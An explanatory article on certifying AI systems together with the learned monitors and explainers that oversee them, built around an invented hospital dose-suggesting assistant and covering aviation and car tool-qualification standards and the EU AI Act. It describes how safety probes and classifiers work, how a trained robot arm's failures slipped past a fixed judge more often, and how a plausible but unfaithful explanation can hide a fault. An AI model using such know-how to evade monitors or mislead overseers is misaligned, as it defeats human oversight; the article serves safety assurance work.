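# Certifying an AI system together with the machine-learned tools that explain or monitor it

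## What is being certified, and the three ways to do it

Certification is an outside body's written assurance that a product meets stated requirements. Airborne equipment and railway signalling have long needed some form of it, and engineers have spent years working out how it could apply to AI systems. Many of these systems are now deployed with other trained models that explain their outputs, block dangerous outputs or monitor them for failures. What does a certificate for an AI system or its checker prove when the checker is also a trained model?

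In an invented example, with invented numbers, hospital doctors use an assistant built on a language model to suggest drug doses. A doctor enters the patient's details and the drug, and the assistant suggests a dose. Two other trained models accompany the assistant. A monitor checks each suggestion before the doctor sees it and blocks those it scores as unsafe. An explainer gives reasons for the dose, for instance that the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. The assistant gives an unsafe dose on 1% of queries. The monitor's supplier tested the monitor on its own collection of unsafe answers, and the monitor missed 5% of them. Similar systems exist in real life. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a trained system that supports the treatment of sepsis in intensive care. One hazard is that the system could needlessly recommend a vasopressor,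 a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

The assistant is the *overseen system*, a system whose outputs another model explains, monitors or filters. The monitor and the explainer are *learned tools*, trained on data instead of built from hand-written rules. Each query is a *demand*, which is safety engineers' term for any one occasion on which a system must respond. For a self-driving car, a demand might be a single hazardous moment in traffic.

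### Certification, conformity assessment and the safety case

Certification is one kind of conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary for the field from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the broader term as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. Testing, inspection and audit can all contribute. The resulting statement is a declaration if the product's maker issues it. It is a certification only if the issuer is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user.

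ISO also defines a specified requirement as any need or expectation that somebody has stated, in detail or in general terms, so a certificate can be no stricter than the requirements behind it. Under ISO's definition, the object of the assessment may be a product, a process, a system, a person or a combination of these. Leaving aside what the law counts as one product, a certifier can therefore treat the hospital's assistant, monitor and explainer as one object or as three.

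The choice already matters for products on the market. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5, which went at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has those safeguards lifted in some areas. A test report on the model alone would apply to both products and omit the difference in their safeguards.

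How much outside checking a product gets depends on the industry. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and others, compares three industries. Railway equipment needs an independent assessor's report before it can get safety approval. In aviation, engineers grade each function from E to A by how bad its loss would be, and the grade determines how rigorously it must be developed. Car equipment has no certificate of its own, although a new vehicle model must meet national and international norms.

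A railway assessor examines both the equipment and its *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". According to Habli and colleagues, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other British industries followed after disasters of their own. Under this approach, a regulator sets the goals and the operator, who knows the plant, has to show how it meets them. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge the method's weaknesses. It can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 found, and critics note a lack of robust evidence that it is effective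 as a form of regulation.

For the hospital, the top claim of a safety case might be that the assistant, with its monitor running, is safe enough to suggest doses for adult inpatients. Narrower claims support it, such as the claim that the monitor catches nearly all unsafe doses. Each of these needs evidence, such as a test report. The argument will also take some claims as true without further support. *Argument-based assurance cases*, from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, calls these assumptions. It helps to look for them first when reading a safety case.

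### Why a trained model is hard to check against a specification

The usual way to check critical software is to write a specification, a list of what the program must do, and then verify that the program does everything on it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses the sine function to show the problem this method has with neural networks. A programmer can code sine as a series formula, with a theoretical bound on the error, and follow each step of the calculation in a log or debugger. A neural network can learn the same function from examples, but then the rule exists only as numerical weights, and the developers have an estimate of its uncertainty instead of an error bound.

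Sine is easy to specify, but "pedestrian" and "unsafe dose" are not. Delseny and colleagues try to specify "pedestrian" using a dictionary. The definition "a person going on foot" leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing it with "person" includes them, but looking up "person" leads to "human", and further definitions never reach anything a camera could measure. The usual maximum dose doesn't define "unsafe dose" either, because a higher dose can be right for one patient and a much lower one can be dangerous for another whose kidneys are failing.

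Developers rely on examples instead, so the white paper treats the training data as part of the specification, and in some cases as the only way to state what the system is for. But data make a poor specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main functional-safety standard for cars, points out that a training set is always incomplete and often has too few dangerous cases, because they are rare. Retraining on the same data may also produce a different model, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

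Enough training data could make up for this in theory, but Delseny and colleagues consider the general approach intractable in practice. It relies on a theorem from learning theory that limits how far a model's error in use can exceed its error on the training data, given the number of examples and the model's complexity. For a deep network with a complexity of 100,000 on the theorem's scale, they calculate that keeping the gap to about one in 100,000 would require at least around 10<sup>15</sup> training examples. Tighter bounds exist for some cases. Methods for certifying whole systems were also scarce at the time. Of the 217 papers that Tambon and colleagues reviewed, mostly from 2015 to 2020, only 14 proposed a way to certify a system with trained parts directly; the rest addressed single problems such as robustness or explanation.

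So developers add a second line of defence. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, reason that since nobody can trust a self-driving car's machine-learned driver to be safe enough, it is natural to add an independent safety system that detects an approaching collision and brakes. Ideally that system is much simpler than the driver, so that engineers can verify it with conventional methods. Developers add explainers because inspectors cannot read the rule in the weights but can examine a stated reason for an output.

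The hospital could have a simple monitor too, with a fixed maximum dose for each drug. Engineers could verify it in an afternoon, but it would miss every dose that is wrong only for the particular patient. The supplier trained a model to catch those doses, so every difficulty with checking the assistant now applies to the monitor too.

### What each tool takes in, puts out and is for

A *monitor* runs beside the overseen system and raises an alarm or intervenes when it scores an input or output as unsafe. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists safety kernels, safety bags and emergency layers as other names for such devices. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a trained monitor that receives the same inputs as the component it oversees and predicts how risky the component's output is. If the risk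 is significant, the system can switch to a backup or restrict what it does.

Monitors for language models differ mainly in what they read. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes two types. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's input and output. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the first model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). Because the model has already computed those numbers, a probe needs little extra computation and can flag a problem in the middle of an answer.

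*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how to build and use a probe for Google's Gemini models. The developers collect the activations of one layer near the middle of the model for every token of a text, and they train the probe on texts with known labels. The probe then turns the activations for a new text into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system can take a protective measure instead of continuing the answer. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe texts but also flags more harmless ones.

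Some products combine the two types. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system for Anthropic's Claude models that uses a probe on the protected model's activations and a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model.

A classifier that filters inputs or outputs is one kind of monitor, and it can return more than yes or no. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a filter that returns a verdict, the main category of harm, a confidence for that category and any further categories that apply. The surrounding software can then block a high-confidence case of cyber abuse and send a low-confidence case of regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. Other monitors look only for unfamiliar inputs. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) cites SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes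 a monitor for inputs outside the expected range. When the monitor detects such an input, a safety response can keep the unreliable output from directly influencing the system's behavior.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor stops failures. *Coverage* is the share of the overseen system's failures that the monitor prevents. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases in which it intervenes. A hospital has to care about both, because if the monitor keeps blocking correct doses, doctors will look for a way around it.

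An *explainer* takes in the overseen system's input and output, and sometimes its activations, and explains why the system gave that output or what is represented inside it. The explanation may be a feature attribution, which scores each input by its contribution to the result (for example, high for kidney function and low for age), or a counterfactual, which is a change to the input that would have changed the result. Some explainers are fixed formulas, but the hospital's is a trained model that writes its explanations in sentences. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reports that Jia and colleagues have used attributions and counterfactuals in clinical safety cases to help people judge whether a model's predictions follow relationships that make medical sense.

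An explainer does not block doses, so it improves safety only if a doctor reads the reason, finds it odd and checks the dose. The dangerous error is therefore a plausible reason for a wrong dose. For either tool, a *joint failure* is a demand on which the overseen system fails and the tool does not reveal the failure.

### Separate, joint and composite certification

In *separate certification*, assessors examine the overseen system and the tool separately, and someone combines the results on paper without having to run the two together. The assistant's file records that it gives unsafe doses on 1% of queries, and the monitor's file records that it misses 5% of unsafe doses.

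*Joint certification* means assessing a fixed version of the system and the tool together, in one assessment, and issuing one certificate for both. For the hospital, the assessor would send queries to the assistant with the monitor and explainer attached and record what reaches the doctor. The certificate would name the versions of all three models.

*Composite certification* first assesses each part alone, then assesses the combination, reusing the earlier evidence where it still applies. Similarly, under ASEMS, a defence project whose subsystems have their own safety cases should integrate these with the safety case for the whole system or reconcile them with it, which helps show that someone has dealt with the interfaces and assumptions.

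Separate certification has an unstated premise that the tool works as well on this system's failures as on the ones it was tested on. To combine the hospital's two files, a certifier would multiply the assistant's 1% rate of unsafe doses by the monitor's 5% miss rate and expect five unsafe doses to get through in every 10,000 queries. But the 5% comes from the supplier's collection of unsafe answers, and the assistant may go wrong in other ways, which the monitor may catch more or less often. The premise is an assumption in the ICO's sense, and the two files contain no evidence for it. Terrosi and colleagues call the same multiplication "illusory" for self-driving cars, because a monitor's coverage depends on the driver it monitors. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray while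 a fixed vision-language model judges from a camera image whether it succeeded. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among the failures in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor, the share that the judge passed as successes rose from 31.1% to 50.0%, because more of them now happened below the tray's rim, where the camera could not see the gap. The study covered one task and one judge, and the trained arm made only 175 such failures. Undetected failures of this kind still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts because the arm failed much less often, but a certifier who multiplied the trained arm's rate of such failures by the judge's old miss rate would have underestimated them.

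## Deciding what belongs inside the certified unit

Before anyone can assess a system together with its tools, someone has to decide which tools to include. The hospital's developers may have used a dozen trained models while building the assistant, including one to label old prescriptions, one to invent difficult patients for testing, and one to show which inputs the assistant was using. Most of these don't affect live queries, and testing every one together with the assistant would be impractical. But if the certified unit leaves out a tool that does affect live queries, that tool may never be tested on the assistant's mistakes.

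Who relies on a tool's output is a better guide to whether the tool belongs inside the certified unit than the type of tool. The output may be used by the running system, by a person operating it, or only by the people who build and assess it. For example, an attribution method might score kidney function as the main reason for a dose. One product may show that result on a doctor's screen, while another product's developers may use the same method only in their laboratory.

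### Sorting tools by who relies on them

A certifier can take the tools one at a time.

1. List every trained model connected with the product, including models that feed or check other tools, and note where each output goes.
2. Suppose that one output is wrong and follow it. If software acts on it before any person decides, the tool belongs inside the unit, together with its threshold and whatever the software does when the tool intervenes.
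3. If a person sees the output while deciding a live case, the tool belongs inside as well. So does the screen that shows it, and the assessor has to study how people use it.
4. If only developers or assessors use the output, the tool stays outside the unit. It needs a check of its own, as strict as the damage its errors could do to the product or to the evidence about it.
5. If a tool has several kinds of user, apply the strictest answer. Then read the safety case and move inside any tool that a claim about the product in use depends on.

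The last step is to find tools that look optional but that the safety case depends on. Suppose the hospital's safety case includes the claim that unsafe doses reach doctors on fewer than one query in a thousand. The assistant gives an unsafe dose on one query in a hundred, so the claim is false with the monitor switched off. The monitor is therefore part of what the hospital wants certified, even if another company makes and sells it under its own name.

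A monitor that blocks an output falls under step 2. One that shows a warning and leaves the decision to a doctor falls under step 3, and it protects the patient only if the doctor reacts. A monitor that writes to a log that developers read once a week cannot stop the dose it flags. The safety case can cite it as a way to find faults and correct them later, but not as protection for the patient receiving that dose, so it belongs outside the unit, in the plan for monitoring the product after release.

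The certifier has little choice but to include a probe in the certified unit, because a probe reads the activations of one version of one model and has no meaningful error rate apart from that model. A text monitor could in principle work with many assistants. The same steps apply to conventional software. If the assistant uses a fixed maximum dose for each drug as a check, that check belongs inside the unit too.

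### Tools that only developers and assessors use

Aviation and the car industry have long had rules for the tools in step 4, known as tool qualification. DO-178C, the airborne software standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, applies these rules to code generators, test tools and similar programs. Developers have to qualify a tool only if it replaces, shortens or automates a step the standard requires and nobody verifies its output as the standard would otherwise demand. An engineer who accepts explanations as evidence therefore has to qualify the explainer, unless a separate test confirms every explanation.

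How much scrutiny a tool needs depends on what its errors could do. In DO-178C, Criterion 1 applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, because a fault in the tool could introduce an error into that software. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that could at worst fail to detect an error. Criterion 2 applies if developers use the tool's results to justify skipping other verification or development work, and Criterion 3 applies otherwise. The criterion and the software's level, from A (most critical) to D, together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

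| Level of the airborne software | Criterion 1: the tool could introduce an error | Criterion 2: it could miss an error, and developers skip other work because of it | Criterion 3: it could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, lists the tasks for each level. At TQL-1, the tool's developers must build and verify it about as rigorously as the most critical flight software. At TQL-5, the tool's users mainly have to write down what they need it to do and show that it does this in the setting where they will use it. They need little or no evidence about how the developers built it.

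Suppose engineers have trained a model to detect runways and use an explainer to look for faults, such as reacting to shadows instead of runway markings. If they use the explainer in addition to all the usual tests, it falls under criterion 3. If it finds nothing and they therefore cancel half of their test flights at dusk, it falls under criterion 2. If they use its scores to choose which training images to delete, its errors can end up in the trained detector, and criterion 1 seems to apply, although the standard was not written with training data in mind. For level A software, the same explainer could need TQL-5, TQL-4 or TQL-1 for these three uses, respectively.

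Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, classifies tools differently. Engineers first judge whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one, and the two possibilities count equally. They then judge how confident they are that another development step would prevent or catch the tool's mistake. A tool that can do neither kind of harm, or whose mistakes another step would almost certainly catch, gets tool confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. Medium confidence leads to level 2 and anything lower to level 3. For a level 3 tool used to develop the most critical functions, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard. For less critical functions, it highly recommends weaker evidence, such as a good record of earlier use.

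The car industry's second question is a useful addition for explainers. If road tests would reveal a model's reliance on shadows anyway, an explainer that misses it does little harm. But developers often use explainers to look for problems that ordinary tests can't find, and then no later step would catch the miss. Both standards also assume that someone can say what a correct output looks like, which is possible for a code generator but much harder for an explanation.

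### Safety components under the EU's AI Act

A certifier cannot set the boundary of the certified unit on engineering grounds alone, because the law also limits the choice. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on the *provider* of a high-risk system, roughly the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) concerns products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those for medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product requires an outside conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits.

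Whether a monitor comes in by the first route depends on whether it is a "safety component", a term whose definition legislators amended in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines a safety component as a component of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function for that product or system, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The amendment adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. A monitor that blocks unsafe doses plainly has that purpose.

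An explainer's status is less clear. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, quality control and a few similar purposes, and a vendor could describe an explainer as user assistance. The next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's draft guidance on the Act, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), counts incorrect outputs as failures and lists preventing a protective response as one form of endangerment. Rechecking an odd dose is a protective response. If an explainer gives a plausible but false reason that persuades a doctor not to recheck, it has arguably failed in a way that endangers health and safety. Neither the Act nor the draft mentions this case, and a court might see it differently.

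The provider has much more control over the intended-purpose test than over the failure test, because it defines the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For the failure test, the European Commission looks at the system's architecture and at what happens when it goes wrong. One of its examples is an AI system that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency. The system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or a fire, even though saving gas isn't a safety function.

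Three passages in the draft bear directly on where to draw the line.

The Commission's list of safety functions includes supervising another system that performs one. The hospital's assistant suggests doses, which is not a safety function, so supervising it does not count. The monitor qualifies because its own purpose is to prevent harm. The supervision passage does cover a second checker that watches the monitor. Without that passage, the second checker's maker could argue that its product never protects anybody directly.

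The European Commission writes that a safety component of a regulated product should be included in that product's overall safety assessment, even if its maker also sells it separately. An add-on, a software update or a remote service can be high-risk too. A monitor that runs on its supplier's servers and reaches the hospital over the internet would therefore belong in the assistant's assessment.

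In the chapter on Annex III uses, the European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system for classification if they form part of a more complex one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Its reason is that a provider could otherwise avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless. The same treatment applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions. Procedural or preparatory functions can remain exempt if they are truly separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence the case.

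When two models are treated as one system for classification, the provider must manage the risks of the whole system and test it, but does not have to measure how the models fail together. The provider could try to meet these duties by testing each model separately and multiplying the failure rates, as if the failures were independent. The draft determines which models belong in the file, but the certifier still has to insist on tests that measure joint failures.

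The guidance may yet change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a target of 2 February, and *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that there is no formal timetable for adopting it. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which still presents a draft. In late November, Uuk (2026) summarized that month's work on the Act in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* without mentioning a final version. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates the amended definition, but it describes a safety function in nearly the same words as the amendment, so those passages should stay in the final version.

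### Dates, assessors and suppliers

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows published European standards is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that one such standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management, and that the rest are still in development.

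Most Annex I products will undergo a single conformity assessment, in which the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law and the AI Act's requirements are included. Depending on the product, the assessment may be carried out by a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. Some safety laws let manufacturers assess the product themselves if they follow the relevant European standards. Under the amended Act, manufacturers may do this for a high-risk system only if they have also applied standards, or official specifications in their place, that cover all the AI requirements.

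A provider who buys a monitor needs information that only the monitor's supplier has. The European Union requires the provider and supplier to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This rule covers suppliers of tools and components as well as whole AI systems, so it applies to the makers of monitors and explainers. Breaking it can now lead to a fine.

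However, the rule does not apply to anyone who makes a tool or component public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A small open-source classifier that blocks unsafe answers could therefore be part of a certified unit even though its developers do not have to tell the provider about its training data or known weaknesses. The provider's own duties stay the same, so it would have to find the weaknesses by testing or choose another monitor.

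### What the Act requires of explanations

Articles 13 and 14, which the 2026 amendment did not change, contain the main rules on explanations. Under Article 13, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the organizations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe any technical measures that help them do so. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it runs. They should be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the available interpretation tools, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and override it when necessary. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organization using it to put in place.

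These articles give a second reason for putting an on-screen explainer inside the unit. If the provider relies on the explainer to show that doctors can interpret the suggested doses, an assessor cannot judge compliance with it switched off. But the Act does not require a separate explainer. It also sets no measure of whether an explanation is faithful to what the model did, so a provider could show that doctors understood the explanations without showing that they were accurate.

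A tool that only the developers use does not satisfy these articles by itself, because the articles concern the people who use the system. Its results can still appear in the technical documentation as evidence.

### Whether a monitor can use the exemption for deviation detectors

Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk class several kinds of Annex III system that don't materially influence decisions. One exemption, which seems suited to monitors, covers a system that detects decision-making patterns, or deviations from earlier patterns, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's example is a system that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. Could a monitor use this exemption while the system it oversees remains high-risk?

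The European Commission states that the exemptions apply only to systems that are high-risk because of Annex III. They therefore do not cover a monitor on an Annex I product, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy.

For an Annex III use, whether the monitor belongs inside the certified unit depends on when it acts. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend whether applicants qualify, and an official makes the decision. A monitor that withholds odd recommendations before the official sees them fails almost every condition in the draft. It acts before the human assessment has begun, when the draft requires that assessment to be complete. The draft also allows the monitor only to compare decisions after the fact, but this one changes the information the official receives. The recommender and the monitor also jointly influence the decision, so the Commission would treat them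 as one system.

A monitor that reviews last month's decisions and reports unusual patterns to a quality team can probably stay outside the certified unit. The European Commission's draft gives a very similar example, a system that analyzes completed eligibility checks without proposing outcomes on live cases. Such a system loses its exemption from high-risk status if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person. In another example from the draft, a system that looks for deviations in recruitment decisions remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

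The difficult case between these two is a checker that compares the official's finished decision with earlier ones just before the letter goes out, and sends the decision back for review if it looks unusual. The Commission accepts that such a comparison may inform a review that changes the result, as long as the review is meaningful and covers everything the official considered. But under another passage in the same draft, a system that meets one of the conditions loses the exemption if it is part of a complex system whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. That passage seems to apply if one company sells the recommender and the checker as a package, but a different company that sells only the checker, to review the officials' work, has a fair argument for the exemption, even though the checker would have exactly the same effect on the applicant's letter in both cases.

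A monitor can be exempt from the high-risk rules even when the system it oversees is not, but only in limited cases. The Commission reads the exemption narrowly because the rules protect fundamental rights. Providers assess for themselves whether a system is exempt, but under the amended Act they must document the assessment and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see their reasoning.

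The safety case provides a practical test. If a provider counts the errors the checker catches when calculating how many wrong decisions reach applicants, it is relying on the checker to influence individual decisions. It then has a weak claim that the checker is exempt for having no material influence. A certifier who finds both claims in the same file should ask the provider to drop one.

### Machinery: learned safety parts inside and outside the machine

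In 2026 the European Union moved machinery to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so most of the Act's rules do not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on transparency and human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, already has its own rule for what the assessment covers. Part A of its Annex I lists the products that always need a notified body, and two entries concern machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Under the regulation, safety components are by definition placed on the market independently. Point 6 covers machinery with embedded systems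 of the same kind that have not been placed on the market independently, but only in respect of those systems.

A factory robot might have a learned planner that chooses its movements and a learned camera system that stops it when a person comes too close. If a sensor company sells the camera system as a separate product, point 5 applies, and the notified body examines the camera system on its own. The robot's maker can then buy it already certified. If the robot's maker trains the camera system itself and builds it in, point 6 applies, and the notified body examines that part of the robot.

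The planner performs no safety function, so neither point requires a notified body to assess it. The robot's maker must still assess the risks of the whole machine, but the notified body's mandatory task centers on the camera system. Yet the planner determines how fast the arm is moving and from which side it approaches when somebody steps in. A camera system certified on its own under point 5 may have passed its tests with a different planner, and its coverage may not carry over to this one.

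By contrast, the Commission's draft on the AI Act would include a separately sold safety component in the safety assessment of the whole product. Under the Machinery Regulation, the same component can have its own certificate, which makes it easier to sell to many robot makers. Point 6 gives the assessor a better chance to examine the planner and camera together, because they arrive in one machine, but its closing words do not require anyone to do so.

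The term "self-evolving" is also awkward, because the regulation does not define it and most learned safety parts stop learning before their makers sell them. A maker could argue that a camera system with fixed weights doesn't evolve and that neither point applies. But the regulation is aimed at safety functions that come from machine learning, so it is safer to ask a notified body before relying on that argument.

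### Aviation: monitoring and explanation as parts of the system

Aviation is also in Section B. The AI Act's requirements apply to it through aviation law. In 2026, the European Union added seven more provisions under which the Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. This notice of proposed amendment is a consultation draft of general specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers systems trained by supervised or unsupervised learning that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA planned a second notice to add the specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation, so the 2025 draft alone does not bind manufacturers.

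The proposal builds on a concept paper that EASA issued in March 2024, which shows the agency's thinking on both kinds of tool most clearly. EASA divides explainability by who needs the explanation. Pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explanations, which must be understandable and arrive in time to be useful. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need explanations that help them examine the system during development or after an event. This division is nearly the same as the one between steps 3 and 4 of the sorting procedure.

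The concept paper discusses monitoring in two places. First, the applicant should design the system so that it can check whether its inputs stay within the conditions it is meant for and whether its outputs stay within set performance limits, and should record the results. Later, the applicant has to decide whether the evidence from development and explanation is enough, or whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection, such as a real-time monitor that disables the learned part and hands over to a conventional backup. In both cases the monitor is part of the system that the applicant must show to be safe.

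EASA calls the learned part of a system an AI/ML constituent, and one constituent may contain several models. A manufacturer could put a learned monitor in the same constituent as the model it monitors or in a separate one. Separate constituents make it easier to gather evidence about each model, but both models must still be included in the assessment of the system.

### Where the hospital's models belong

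The hospital's assistant is medical software. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions almost always needs assessment by a notified body, and it belongs in the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death. The assistant may well fall into that class, since a wrong dose of some drugs can kill. It is itself a regulated product under Annex I of the AI Act, which makes it high-risk through Article 6(1) from 2 August 2028. Neither the assistant nor its monitor can use the exemption for deviation detectors.

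The monitor blocks a dose before the doctor sees it, so it falls under step 2 and belongs inside the unit. The law supports the same answer, because the monitor's purpose is to prevent harm. The unit has to include more than the model, so the file must state the threshold and describe what happens after a block. If the doctor sees an empty box and types a dose from memory, the monitor has replaced one danger with another. If the query goes to a pharmacist, the assessor needs to know whether one is available at night.

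The explainer belongs inside under step 3 because the doctor reads the reason it gives while deciding whether to accept the dose. This applies even if its maker would prefer to call it user assistance and leave it out. Testing it as part of the unit means showing real doctors right and wrong doses with the explainer's reasons attached, and recording which wrong doses they accept.

Suppose the developers also use a separate attribution tool, but only in their laboratory. It shows that the assistant gives great weight to kidney function, as it should. Under step 4, this tool stays outside the certified unit. Medical device law does not use aviation's three criteria, but an assessor can borrow them. If the attribution results supplement a full set of tests, a modest check of the tool is enough. If the developers have tested fewer patients with kidney disease because of those results, the tool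 needs more scrutiny, and the assessor would be right to ask for some of the missing tests as well. If the developers later show the same attributions on the doctor's screen, the tool becomes part of the certified unit.

The supplier's 5% miss rate was not measured on this assistant's mistakes, so the assistant's maker needs to run the monitor on the assistant's own unsafe doses. The written agreement between the two companies should make this possible by giving the maker at least access to the exact version of the monitor on sale, a description of the supplier's test collection, and a list of known failures. A supplier may not want to reveal the collection itself, since anyone who has it could learn how to evade the monitor. In that case, the notified body could examine the collection in confidence while the assistant's maker receives only the results.

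The hospital is in a weaker position if it buys the assistant first and adds another company's monitor a year later, because nobody has assessed the two together. If adding the monitor counts as a substantial modification of the assistant, the hospital may take on a provider's duties under the AI Act. The monitor's maker may also have duties under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires the whole combination to be safe when a manufacturer intends a device for use with other devices or equipment. If the monitor's instructions name this assistant, its maker should have evidence that the combination is safe. If they name no assistant, the hospital should ask which ones the maker has tested, and should not connect the monitor to live queries until it has results for its own assistant.

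## Testing an explainer

Suppose the hospital's explainer writes that the assistant chose a low dose because the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. This reason is *faithful* if kidney function contributed to that choice, and *plausible* if a doctor finds it convincing. A reason can have either property without the other, and a doctor who reads a plausible but unfaithful reason for a wrong dose may stop checking the dose.

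It is easy to mistake a more plausible explainer for a more faithful one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that suggests insulin doses and an explainer that scores the effect of each input, and of pairs of inputs, on the dose. The explainer finds its scores by minimizing a sum of two terms. The first is small when the scores reproduce what the network does as inputs are swapped in and out. The second penalizes scores that contradict medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3, and the blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explainer reported that this combination lowered the suggested dose, though by medical reasoning it should not. After the team added a penalty, the explainer reported that the combination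 raised the dose.

He and colleagues treat the first explanation as a mistake by the explainer. It may have been, since the scores are estimates from a sample. But the network may actually have lowered the dose, in which case the first explanation revealed a dangerous fault and the second hid it. The penalty did not change the network, and it cannot improve the fit between the scores and the network's sampled outputs, although it may remove some noise. Specialists rated 74.3% of the final explainer's items as fully correct, up from 52.5%, but these ratings measure plausibility, because the specialists judged the items against medical guidance and their own expertise.

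An odd explanation can also be right. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, about a kind of explainer described below, calls far-fetched explanations "implausible" rather than false because nobody can rule out that they describe what the model computed.

Since the true cause of an output is usually unknown, testers have to turn the explanation into a prediction. For example, if poor kidney function lowered a patient's dose, the same patient with healthy kidneys should get a higher one. Under the criterion researchers call *counterfactual simulatability*, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what the system would do with a changed input.

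### Feature attributions

The simplest feature attribution method scores each input by its gradient, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as an average patient, to the actual one. SHAP scores inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players.

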